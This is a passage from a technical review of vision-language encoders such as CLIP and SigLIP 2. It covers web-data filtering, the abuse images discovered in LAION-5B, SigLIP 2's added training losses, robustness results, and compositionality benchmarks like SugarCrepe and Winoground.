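LAION, a non-profit organisation, instead used CLIP to filter the pairs. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) also started from Common Crawl. They dropped captions of fewer than five characters and very small image files, then computed the cosine similarity of each remaining image and caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28, and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26 with a multilingual version of CLIP. This removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion are in English. LAION published the captions, scores and image links, but not the images.

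The filter takes little compute and removes captions unrelated to the picture. It also removes some accurate captions because they are generic. For example, the length rule removes the caption "dog", which Xu and colleagues use as an argument against such rules.

A contest organised the following year made it possible to compare filters fairly. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, fixed the model, the training code and the amount of computation, and let participants change only the data. They supplied a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, from which they had removed near-copies of test images, and scored each resulting model on 38 tests. The smallest version of the contest takes four hours on one GPU. The largest takes 81 hours on 512 GPUs and gave these results with a ViT-L/14:

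| Pairs kept from the pool | Number | ImageNet | Altered versions of ImageNet | Retrieval | All 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rules for English pairs | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score that also resemble ImageNet images | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

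The best set overall has about a ninth of the pairs in the pool. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so the gain comes from which pairs the filter keeps. Part of the gain on ImageNet is by design, because the winning filter groups images by their CLIP embeddings and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 6.9 points and the average over all tests by 4.2. LAION's rules remained better for retrieval, the task of finding the right image for a text or the right text for an image.

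Choices made before filtering also affect results. When Xu and colleagues applied their method to the DataComp pool, a billion pairs gave slightly worse results than 400 million from Meta's pool. They suspect the cause was DataComp's link extractor, which kept only addresses starting with "http" and so missed websites that use shortened internal links.

Developers can go further than using a CLIP score by training a data filtering network specifically to select pairs. A model that does well on ImageNet can select worse training data than a less accurate model trained on a small, clean dataset. He (2023) reports in the trade publication Synced that a ViT-H trained on DFN-5B, the best dataset built this way, reached 84.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

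### What one encoder passes on to the next

CLIP had several roles in these datasets besides scoring captions. LAION used CLIP embeddings in its detectors for pornographic and otherwise inappropriate images, and in the model that selected its subset of attractive images. DataComp's detector for explicit images also uses CLIP features, and its developers trained it on data assembled for LAION-5B. Tschannen and colleagues at Google similarly used one SigLIP 2 model to select data for another. In a final stage of training for the small B/16 model, they used a larger model to help select which half of each group of 64,000 pairs to train on.

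If CLIP fails to recognise something, it gives a low score even to a correct caption. The filter then removes the pair, and the next model has fewer chances to learn what CLIP missed. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that by filtering with CLIP "we also incur its flaws and model biases". Xu and colleagues call such filtering a form of distillation, the training of one model to imitate another.

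A model trained on CLIP-filtered data can outperform the CLIP model that filtered it. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp's best set reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for the OpenAI model of the same size that selected the data. The filter only decides which pairs stay, and the new model learns from the original images and captions. The new model is therefore more likely to inherit the filter's gaps than a limit on accuracy.

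The evaluation of SigLIP 2 contains a possible example of a filter biasing a model toward the data the filter was tuned on. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the data filtering network behind DFN had been fine-tuned on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr, two collections of captioned photos. Compared with a SigLIP 2 model of similar size, the DFN model is better at finding COCO images from their captions (59.6% against 54.7%) and almost equal on ImageNet (82.2% against 82.5%). It is well behind on ObjectNet (74.8% against 83.0%), for which people were paid to photograph objects in their own homes. These results are consistent with bias from the filter, but the two models also differ in other ways.

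### Other languages

OpenAI's queries were in English, and so were almost all the datasets built to imitate OpenAI's. WebLI, the Google collection used for SigLIP, contains text from the public web in 109 languages, according to Google Research's *PaLI* announcement. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues took 90% of the pairs from English pages and 10% from pages in other languages, and filtered the data to reduce demographic bias.

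Training on more languages had usually made models worse in English. The multilingual version of the first SigLIP, for example, scores 1.5 points below the English one on ImageNet. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *MetaCLIP 2* that this loss is avoidable. They built a separate list of entries for each of more than 300 languages, because a string like "mit" can be a university in English and the word for "with" in German. They also set each language's cap so that rare entries make up about 6% of its matches, as in English. According to their conference slides, the resulting set has five billion pairs, about two billion of them English.

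Using a separate cap for each language, rather than the English cap for all of them, raised a small model's ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%. That was still below the 67.5% of an English-only model. Chuang and colleagues needed both more training and a larger model to close the gap. They increased the batch size 2.3 times to keep the number of English pairs in training the same. A ViT-L/14 still scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet than with English-only training, but the larger ViT-H/14 scored 0.9 points higher, reaching 81.3%.

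SigLIP 2 still outperforms MetaCLIP 2 on ImageNet, scoring 83.2% with a model of comparable size. MetaCLIP 2 leads by 50.2% to 40.8% when the class names are in 280 other languages. More web data alone may not improve English results much further, since Chuang and colleagues cite mixed results from an attempt to expand WebLI from 10 billion to 100 billion examples.

### Robustness and rare concepts

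CLIP loses less accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on sketches, unusual camera angles and other images that differ from standard photos. This robustness could come from the captions, the loss or the variety of the training images. To test these explanations, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues found the original Flickr text for about 460,000 ImageNet photos and trained CLIP-style models on those pairs (*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, 2022). The models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. Captions and a contrastive loss are therefore not enough to produce this robustness, and the researchers conclude that its main cause is the diversity of the training data.

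Two datasets of the same size can give similar ImageNet scores but quite different robustness, as a comparison of LAION-400M with OpenAI's dataset shows. Schuhmann and colleagues trained models on LAION-400M using OpenAI's recipe. Their ViT-L/14 was 2.8 points less accurate than OpenAI's on ImageNet and 9.1 points less accurate on ObjectNet. Their smaller ViT-B/32, however, was 7.1 points more accurate than OpenAI's on sketches.

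Whether this counts as generalisation depends on what the training data contain. A model that has seen millions of drawings does not need to generalise from photos to recognise a drawing. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the LAION images most similar to the test images and found that CLIP stayed fairly robust. In a stricter follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained CLIP only on natural photos. Its accuracy on drawings and other renditions fell substantially, so a good part of the apparent generalisation came from having seen similar images.

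The number of examples of each concept also matters. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This is a serious problem for rare concepts, given that more than a fifth of MetaCLIP's entries had no match in 1.6 billion pairs.

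A correlation like this does not prove that frequency is the cause, since rare things may also be harder to recognise. MetaCLIP provides some experimental evidence. Xu and colleagues drew two sets from a larger pool, one of a billion pairs with the cap at 20,000 and one of 2.5 billion with the cap at 170,000. Rare entries make up a larger share of the smaller set. Training on the smaller set gave better results on bird species (83.1% against 80.1% with a ViT-L/14) and about the same average over 26 tasks.

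Later findings are somewhat more encouraging. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP suffers less from uneven data than an ordinary classifier does, partly because training compares only the concepts within each batch. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occur together in its training data and could predict its performance from the frequencies of the individual objects. This suggests that a rare combination of common things is not a problem in itself.

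### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal images from LAION-5B with a filter based on CLIP embeddings. They labelled other offensive material but left it in so that researchers could study it. They advised using the dataset only for academic research, but developers still trained widely used image generators on it, including Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the filter had failed. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, then searched for images similar to the matches. These methods found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008. Thiel considered this an undercount, partly because many links no longer worked. LAION withdrew the dataset and, after working with child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links,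 published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The removal did not change models already trained on the old version.

### What closed data keeps from outsiders

Thiel could search LAION-5B because its links were public. Only OpenAI can search CLIP's training set this way, and only Google can search WebLI. Chuang and colleagues trace WebLI to Google Image Search, but outsiders cannot test how its selection works. The public does not know whether either collection contains illegal images.

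For the same reason, outsiders cannot count how often a concept occurs in the training data, find the examples behind a particular error, or confirm that test images were absent. OpenAI looked for overlap between the training and test images and found that it rarely made much difference, but others cannot verify this.

Public lists of links have weaknesses too. Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion images and obtained 16.8 billion. Because images can become unavailable over time, two teams that use the same list at different times may train on different data. An attacker can also replace the image behind a link, so DataComp includes a fingerprint of every image that users can check for changes.

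A reconstructed dataset can only partly substitute for the original. MetaCLIP follows OpenAI's description closely, but its model is almost 15 points worse than CLIP at reading handwritten digits. Counting the digits in MetaCLIP's data would not explain why CLIP reads them better.

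## What SigLIP 2 adds to the training

CLIP and the first SigLIP compute their loss from a single vector per image, which does little to make each patch feature describe its own location. Training changes SigLIP's patch features only through their effect on the pooled vector. Information about a dog in the left corner can therefore be stored in the feature for a patch of sky on the right without changing the loss. This is a problem for the many systems that use the patch features instead of the embedding.

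Web captions make it worse, because they usually name the main object and leave out where things are. *TIPS* (Maninis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image of a black SUV parked in front of a building, captioned "2007 Cadillac Escalade for sale dealership $30k".

Better image-text matching does not by itself fix the patch features. At 224 pixels, SigLIP's So400m model, with about 400 million parameters in its image encoder, reaches 82.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for CLIP's ViT-L/14. But CLIP does better on all six tests of segmentation, depth and surface orientation that Tschannen and colleagues report. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (*Perception Encoder*, 2025) found a likely mechanism in a 50-layer encoder that Meta trained mainly by matching images with captions. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mostly to its surroundings. From layer 33 on, every patch attends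 to the same few background patches, which collect information about the whole image.

SigLIP 2 keeps the sigmoid loss and adds three others, two of which act directly on the patch features.

| Loss | Used from | Input | Output that it shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid loss | Start | Full images and their alt-texts | Image and text embeddings |
| Decoder loss | Start | Patch features, with a caption, phrase or box | Patch features |
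| Self-distillation | 80% of training | Eight partial views and one full view of an image | Image embedding |
| Masked prediction | 80% of training | A full view with half its patches hidden | Patch features |

### The decoder

The decoder is a transformer that produces text from the patch features. It has half as many layers as the text encoder, plus cross-attention layers, in which each text position draws on the patches. It connects to the image encoder before pooling. For every image, it has three tasks:

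1. Write the caption.
2. Given a phrase that describes part of the image, predict the coordinates of a box around that part.
3. Given the coordinates of a box, write the phrase.

The last two tasks come from *LocCa* (2024), which trained an image encoder through such a decoder. The decoder can do these tasks only if the patch features encode both what is in the image and where.

Software draws the bounding boxes. It extracts short word sequences from the alt-text, and a detector that accepts free-text descriptions searches the image for them and for a fixed list of object categories. For half of the captions, the decoder must predict all the words at once, so it cannot use earlier words to predict later ones and depends more on the image.

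The decoder loss and the sigmoid loss have equal weight. Google did not release the decoder, whose only purpose was to improve the encoder.

### Self-distillation and masked prediction

After 32 billion of the 40 billion examples, Tschannen and colleagues copy the image encoder. The copy is the teacher, and the encoder in training is the student. The teacher does not learn from the loss. After each step, its weights move slightly towards the student's:

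θ_teacher ← μ θ_teacher + (1 − μ) θ_student

with μ just below 1, which makes the teacher a running average of recent students.

Self-distillation comes from *SILC* (2023), which argues that matching images with captions does not focus on the local detail that segmentation and detection need. The teacher receives the full image, and the student receives eight crops of it. The student's pooled vector for each crop has to match the teacher's, so a crop that shows only a dog's ear should give nearly the same vector as the whole photo.

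To compare the two vectors, a small extra network turns each into a long list of scores. In the version of Maninis and colleagues, the loss for one image is

L = −Σₘ softmax((pᵗ − c)/τₜ) · log softmax(pᵐ/τₛ)

where pᵗ holds the teacher's scores, pᵐ the student's scores for crop m, and τₜ and τₛ control how sharp the two distributions are. The vector c is a running average of the teacher's scores. Subtracting it discourages a trivial solution in which every image gets the same scores.

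Masked prediction applies the same kind of loss to individual patches. Teacher and student receive the same view, but a learned placeholder replaces 50% of the student's patches. At each hidden position, the student predicts the teacher's features, rather than the pixels, from the surrounding patches.

The sigmoid and decoder losses still use the original image, since cropping could remove things that the caption mentions. Self-distillation has four times the weight of masked prediction. Tschannen and colleagues reduce both weights for every model size except So400m, to balance patch-level quality against whole-image quality. The smallest model uses a quarter of the original weights. They add self-distillation and masked prediction late in training to limit the extra computation and memory.

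### Fixed resolution and NaFlex

The main run uses images of 256 by 256 pixels and learns position embeddings for a 16 by 16 grid of patches. For other resolutions, Tschannen and colleagues resume from the checkpoint at 95% of training, resize the position embeddings to the new grid, and finish training at the new resolution with all the losses. Fine-tuning the finished model, the more common method, did not work well at every resolution. Each resolution needs its own set of weights, and the encoder still resizes every image to a square regardless of its shape.

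NaFlex is a variant that handles several resolutions with one set of weights and roughly preserves the image's aspect ratio. The user sets a maximum number of patches, and preprocessing resizes the image to stay within that limit, making both sides multiples of the patch size and changing the aspect ratio as little as possible. With a limit of 256, an image twice as wide as it is high becomes 22 by 11 patches, or 242. Padding fills the other 14 positions, and the attention layers ignore it.

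Training for NaFlex branches off from the main run at 90% completion, and each batch then gets a randomly drawn limit of between 128 and 1,024 patches per image. The final tenth of the run is 3.75 times as long as usual so that the model sees enough examples at every limit. NaFlex training leaves out self-distillation and masked prediction to keep the computation manageable.

NaFlex helps most with documents and screens at low resolution. With 256 patches, the Base-size NaFlex finds the right scientific figure for a caption 19.7% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the standard model. With 1,024 patches, the So400m NaFlex does worse than the standard model on the same test (32.6% against 35.9%). NaFlex works well at sequence lengths between those used in training but poorly outside that range.

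### Examples chosen by a teacher

The two fixed-resolution Base models, B/16 and B/32, train on another 4 billion examples with only the sigmoid loss. Their teacher is a fully trained So400m model that Tschannen and colleagues first fine-tuned on a billion high-quality examples, and it is used only to help select training pairs. Teacher and student both score the candidate pairs, and the student trains on those with the highest "learnability", meaning pairs that the teacher handles well but the student does not yet. B/16 trains on half of the candidates and B/32 on a quarter.

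### Gains over SigLIP

Each cell gives SigLIP's score followed by SigLIP 2's, in percent. The two models in each comparison have nearly the same number of parameters and use about the same number of patches.

| Test | B/16, 256 pixels | L/16, 256 pixels | So400m/14, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.7 → 79.1 | 80.5 → 82.5 | 82.2 → 83.2 |
| Finding a COCO image from its caption | 47.4 → 53.2 | 51.2 → 54.7 | 50.8 → 55.1 |
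| The same in 36 languages (XM3600) | 22.5 → 40.7 | 30.9 → 46.5 | 16.0 → 47.9 |
| Boxes for described objects (RefCOCO) | 64.1 → 83.8 | 67.3 → 86.0 | 64.7 → 86.4 |
| Segmentation (PASCAL) | – | – | 72.0 → 77.1 |

The RefCOCO test trains a new decoder on the frozen patch features, and the segmentation test trains a single linear layer. The segmentation score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes.

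The gains are much smaller when the encoder itself is fine-tuned for the task. On COCO object detection, the fine-tuned So400m model scores 45.2 with SigLIP 2, compared with 44.3 with SigLIP. SigLIP 2 does worse in one result, where the So400m model's accuracy at 224 pixels on a landmark recognition test falls from 74.1% to 65.6%.

In multilingual retrieval, SigLIP 2 still trails mSigLIP, the multilingual version of the first SigLIP. At So400m size and 256 pixels, mSigLIP finds the right image for 50.0% of captions and the right caption for 62.8% of images. SigLIP 2 reaches 48.1% and 57.5%, but it scores 2.6 points higher on ImageNet.

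### Which ingredient causes which gain

Tschannen and colleagues do not report versions of SigLIP 2 with one ingredient removed. The evidence for individual ingredients comes mostly from other models.

There is strong evidence that the localisation gain comes from the decoder. On RefCOCO, a Large-size encoder trained only on captioning scores 60.6%. LocCa, which adds the two box tasks, scores 88.3%, slightly more than SigLIP 2. The box tasks therefore seem to matter much more than captioning. Tschannen and colleagues suspect that SigLIP 2 falls short of LocCa because some of SigLIP 2's training data is not in English.

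For self-distillation and masked prediction, Maninis and colleagues ran a proper ablation, adding one ingredient at a time to a Base-size CLIP model:

| Training | PASCAL segmentation | Depth error | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Finding a Flickr image from its caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss, web captions | 64.4% | 0.620 | 76.9% | 62.9% |
| With self-distillation | 70.3% | 0.589 | 79.1% | 67.0% |
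| With masked prediction as well | 75.9% | 0.511 | 79.0% | 67.6% |

Self-distillation improves everything, while masked prediction mainly improves segmentation and depth. Better captions can have an equally large effect. Replacing the web captions with machine-written ones, while keeping CLIP's loss, raised segmentation to 74.5% but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 70.0%. These results don't establish how much each loss contributes to SigLIP 2's gain in segmentation, because its decoder also trains the patch features.

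The sources of the zero-shot gains are less clear. NaFlex offers a rough test because it lacks both late losses. At So400m size with 256 patches, it scores 83.5% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for the standard model, so these losses probably add little to whole-image accuracy at that size. Tschannen and colleagues attribute the especially large gains of the Base models to the teacher's choice of examples. But the Base-size NaFlex, which also skips that stage, reaches 78.5%, which closes about three quarters of the gap between SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Its longer final phase may account for some of its gain.

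The multilingual gain needs none of the new losses, because mSigLIP does better with the sigmoid loss alone. Multilingual data is the likely cause.

### Rival recipes

SigLIP 2's patch features contain location information that is hard to extract using its text embeddings. With the So400m model, a trained linear layer scores 41.8% in segmentation on the ADE20k dataset. Cao and colleagues tested a training-free method that assigns each patch the class whose name has the most similar embedding. The same model scored only 15.6% with this method.

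TIPSv2 changes masked prediction so that the loss also applies to the visible patches. Without this change, the representations of those patches can hold any information that helps predict the hidden ones. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the change raised the training-free score on ADE20k from 3.5% to 17.6%. Hiding patches is still necessary. In a smaller model, the score was 13.6% with three quarters of the patches hidden and 1.0% with none hidden. The finished Large-size TIPSv2 reaches 24.7%. On ImageNet classification, the largest TIPSv2 scores 80.7%, compared with 85.0% for the largest SigLIP 2.

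Larger SigLIP 2 models score lower on the training-free test, from 16.4% for Base down to 13.9% for the largest. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their earlier models, where a small model trained to copy a large model's patch features far outperformed the large one. Such copying is a poor explanation for the SigLIP 2 results, because the SigLIP 2 Base models were not trained that way.

Meta's Perception Encoder relies almost entirely on CLIP's loss and improves the rest of the training. Bolya and colleagues made eight changes in sequence to a Large-size CLIP model, keeping the data fixed and the computation about the same. Doubling the batch to 64,000 added 0.6 points on ImageNet, and a final stage at higher resolution added 0.5. Fine-tuning the largest model on 22 million videos with machine-written captions then raised retrieval of COCO images from 53.1% to 58.1%. That model scores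 85.4% on ImageNet, compared with 85.0% for the largest SigLIP 2, but its image encoder has 1.9 billion parameters instead of 1.1 billion, and it trained on more than twice as many examples.

Meta's model has its best features for locating things in the middle of the network. In a test that tracks objects through video by comparing patch features, its layer 32 scores 56.8 and its last layer 42.8. The first SigLIP drops from 48.7 at its best layer to 36.3 at its last, while SigLIP 2 drops less, from 51.4 to 45.3. SigLIP 2's new losses may have helped keep location information in the output, though it was also tested at a higher resolution. Meta needed a further training stage to keep this information in its model's output. It trained the last layer to match the model's own layer 41 and to group patches as SAM 2.1, a segmentation model, does. This raised the last layer's tracking score to 61.5.

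*When Does Sharing Work?*, a study from Alibaba, starts from the finished SigLIP 2 and trains one So400m encoder on images, video, sound, and video with sound, using the sigmoid loss for all four. The encoder handles sound and pictures differently only in the first step, which turns the input into vectors. Every weight update combines gradients from all four kinds of data so that none dominates. On the MSR-VTT benchmark, accuracy in finding videos from descriptions rises from 41.3% to 54.2%. ImageNet accuracy falls from 84.1% to 83.1%, and accuracy on sketches falls by 3.5 points, but accuracy in finding the caption for a COCO image rises from 71.7% to 74.3%. The study credits joint training with improving results for every type of input, but it gives no results for encoders trained separately on the same data. The COCO gain could also come from the 170 million image-text pairs in the new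 training set, many of which have detailed machine-written captions.

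## What the representations capture and what they miss

CLIP and SigLIP learn what many things look like by matching images with captions. But they often miss which object has which colour, how many objects there are, or which one is on top. Some of these failures come from the encoders, and others from how the similarity score or a downstream model uses their output.

### Class names as a linear classifier

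An ordinary image classifier stores one weight vector per class. It computes the dot product of each weight vector with the image's feature vector and picks the class with the highest result. Training sets the weights from labelled examples. Zero-shot classification has the same form, but the text encoder supplies the weights. If x is the image embedding and w₁, …, w_K are the embeddings of K class descriptions, the probability of class k is

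p(k | x) = exp(t wₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(t wⱼ·x)

Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP's zero-shot classifier is multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, with input and weight vectors of length one and no bias. The text encoder runs once per class to produce the weights, which the user can then store and apply to any number of images.

The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. In a set of pet photos, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but without that context the word could equally mean an athlete. Single words are also rare in CLIP's training data, where most captions are full sentences. Replacing each class name with a sentence such as "A photo of a crane." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. Naming the category also helps, as in "a photo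 of a boxer, a type of pet".

OpenAI gained another 3.5 points on ImageNet by using 80 templates, such as "a photo of a big crane" and "a photo of a small crane", and averaging the 80 embeddings for each class. The dot product with an average is the average of the dot products, so the averaged embeddings combine 80 classifiers but take no more computation to run than one. Over 36 datasets, better wording and averaging together added almost five points, about as much as quadrupling the model's computation.

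Radford and colleagues compared using CLIP with only class names to training linear classifiers on its image features with a few labelled examples per class. On average, the class names did as well as four examples per class. The number of examples needed to match them varies a lot between datasets, from less than one for satellite images and flowers to 16 for ImageNet and 184 for facial expressions. A name can be more useful than an example because it specifies the concept directly, while a photo of a dog on a beach could illustrate either "dog" or "beach".

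### CLIP's results in 2021

CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet counts only the top-ranked class. The correct class was among the top five for 95% of the images.

Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP with a supervised baseline, a linear classifier on ResNet-50 features, on 27 datasets. The baseline was trained on all the labelled examples in each dataset, while CLIP was given only the class names. CLIP scored higher on 16 datasets, including by 28.9 points on car models, 23.2 on identifying the country where a photo was taken, and 22.5 on dishes of food. It scored lower by 37.1 points on the satellite images of EuroSAT, 34.0 on judging the distance to the nearest car, 18.4 on German traffic signs, and 18.2 on counting objects in computer-generated scenes. People without special training can reliably do several of the tasks where it scored lower.

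Newer encoders of the same kind reach about 85% on ImageNet but still have difficulty with satellite images. *Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026), which presents an encoder from the French company Mistral, reports tests of 14 recent embedding models, none of which exceeded 77.8% on RESISC45, another satellite dataset. Scores for identifying aircraft models ranged from 9.8% to 77.7%. The model that scored 9.8% reached 77.8% on ImageNet, so a good ImageNet score is a poor guide to performance in a specialised field.

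### Robustness and fine-tuning

CLIP's robustness probably comes mostly from its varied training data. To show how robust CLIP is, Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet but learned from ImageNet's labels.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2, new photos collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
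| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet, objects photographed at home | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A, photos that fool ordinary classifiers | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A consists of photos that a ResNet had misclassified. The other rows have no such bias against ResNets.

A zero-shot classifier never trained on ImageNet's photos, so it can't rely on their peculiar regularities when it classifies other images. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet removes part of this advantage. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with three years of progress on that benchmark. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet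 and 2.8 on sketches.

The encoder stayed frozen in that experiment. Fine-tuning its weights can do more damage. When Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 in *TRACER*, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% to 82.8%, but average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 57.1%. Some individual changes were larger, including a gain of 10.6 points on ImageNetV2 and a loss of 10.7 on ImageNet-A. The encoder's later layers moved furthest from their original representations.

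Their analysis, which treats the encoder as a single linear map, suggests that this happens because fine-tuning overwrites how the encoder handles the directions that the new images span and leaves the other directions alone. A second loss that keeps the outputs close to a teacher's can preserve some of the old behaviour. With the original CLIP as a fixed teacher, the average on the altered sets recovered to 59.6%, but a fixed teacher also holds back learning of the new task. A teacher that averages the model's recent weights ends up too close to the model to restrain it. TRACER's teacher averages the whole course of training, with extra weight on the start and the end. It reached 65.5% on the altered sets and 82.8% on ImageNet, so fine-tuning does not have to reduce robustness.

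### Why training rarely depends on word order

Suppose a training batch contains a photo of a horse eating grass. Nearly all of the other 32,767 captions describe something else, so a model that only checks whether "horse" and "grass" fit the picture will almost always find the right caption. Word order matters only if the batch contains another caption with the same nouns in different roles. If one caption in a million is like this, only about 3% of batches will contain one.

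The same reasoning applies to numbers, spatial relations and negation. Counting has little effect on the loss unless captions like "two dogs on a sofa" and "three dogs on a sofa" appear in the same batch, which seldom happens when batches are random. In theory, the ideal score separates them, because people rarely write "three dogs" under a picture of two. But ignoring the difference so seldom raises the loss much that training does little to correct it.

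*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models need information about order to do well at standard image-text retrieval. A bag of words records which words occur but not their order. The team shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval datasets, COCO and Flickr30k. In other runs, they cut the images into strips or nine squares and shuffled those. Most models found the right caption or image almost as often as before. A model that ignores order can therefore be nearly perfect at retrieval on ordinary data, and because CLIP is trained on a retrieval task, such a model can also have a low CLIP loss. These results don't show whether CLIP itself ignores word order, since testing that requires captions that differ only in word order.

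### ARO and SugarCrepe

ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), the benchmark from the same paper, has more than 50,000 such cases. In the relation test, the model is given a picture and chooses between captions like "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". The attribute test swaps adjectives, so a picture of a crouched cat near an open door is paired with a false caption about an open cat and a crouched door. In the two order tests, the model chooses among the true caption and four scrambled versions of it.

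| ARO test | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/32 | After training on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP does better than chance on all four tests, so it doesn't treat captions purely as bags of words, but its margin on relations and attributes is small. Averaged by relation, it scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

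The last column shows NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues made by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO with difficult wrong answers. They gave each image an extra caption with nouns, adjectives or phrases swapped, and filled the batches with similar-looking images. The gains are large, and NegCLIP is still about as good as CLIP at ordinary classification and retrieval.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that such gains can be misleading. Many false captions in ARO and similar benchmarks are absurd or ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without using the image. Two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar, between them beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. This problem casts much more doubt on high scores than on low ones. CLIP did poorly on ARO's relations and attributes even though a shortcut was available.

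SugarCrepe removes the shortcut of picking the true caption from its text alone. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible false captions, and the researchers removed those that fit the image. They then selected a subset in which the text-only models' scores favour the true caption no more often than the false one. The resulting 7,512 examples have two captions each, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the text-only models score about that.

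| Change in the false caption | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Best of 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another object | 94.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Another attribute | 79.2% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Another relation | 65.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Two objects swapped | 60.2% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Two attributes swapped | 62.3% | 74.9% | 100% |
| An object added | 78.3% | 93.1% | 99% |
| An attribute added | 71.5% | 86.1% | 99% |

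The argument about batches predicts this pattern, in which the models do well when a noun changes and badly when the same words change places. Size alone doesn't help with swapped objects. OpenAI's smallest and largest ResNet models both score 61.8%, although the largest has six times as many parameters.

NegCLIP looks less impressive on SugarCrepe. It scores 75.3% on swaps, compared with 63.3% for the original CLIP, but fine-tuning CLIP on COCO without hard negatives gives 70.8%. The hard negatives therefore account for only 4.5 of the 12 points gained. The rest may reflect familiarity with COCO, which is also the source of SugarCrepe's images.

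Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe because the words "no" and "not" would reveal which captions were false. When they trained a model with false captions that contained inserted negations, it reached 99.5% on more captions of that kind, while its SugarCrepe scores stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. It could have done this by lowering the score of any caption with "no" or "not" in it, which would make it worse at recognising a true negative statement such as "a street with no cars".

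### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids text-only shortcuts in a different way. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions with exactly the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption is right for only one of the images, so a model can't match them by judging how plausible the caption is.

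A model passes the text score on an item if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. It passes the image score if each caption scores higher with its own image. The group score requires both. Random scores would pass 25%, 25% and 16.7% of the time, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) notes. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, report these results:

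| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score | Correct pairing has the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 64.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.3% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 65.5% |
| SigLIP Base | 33.0% | 13.0% | 10.3% | 67.3% |
| SigLIP So400m | 37.3% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 70.0% |

SigLIP 2 is hardly different. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 13.3% for the largest SigLIP 2 model.

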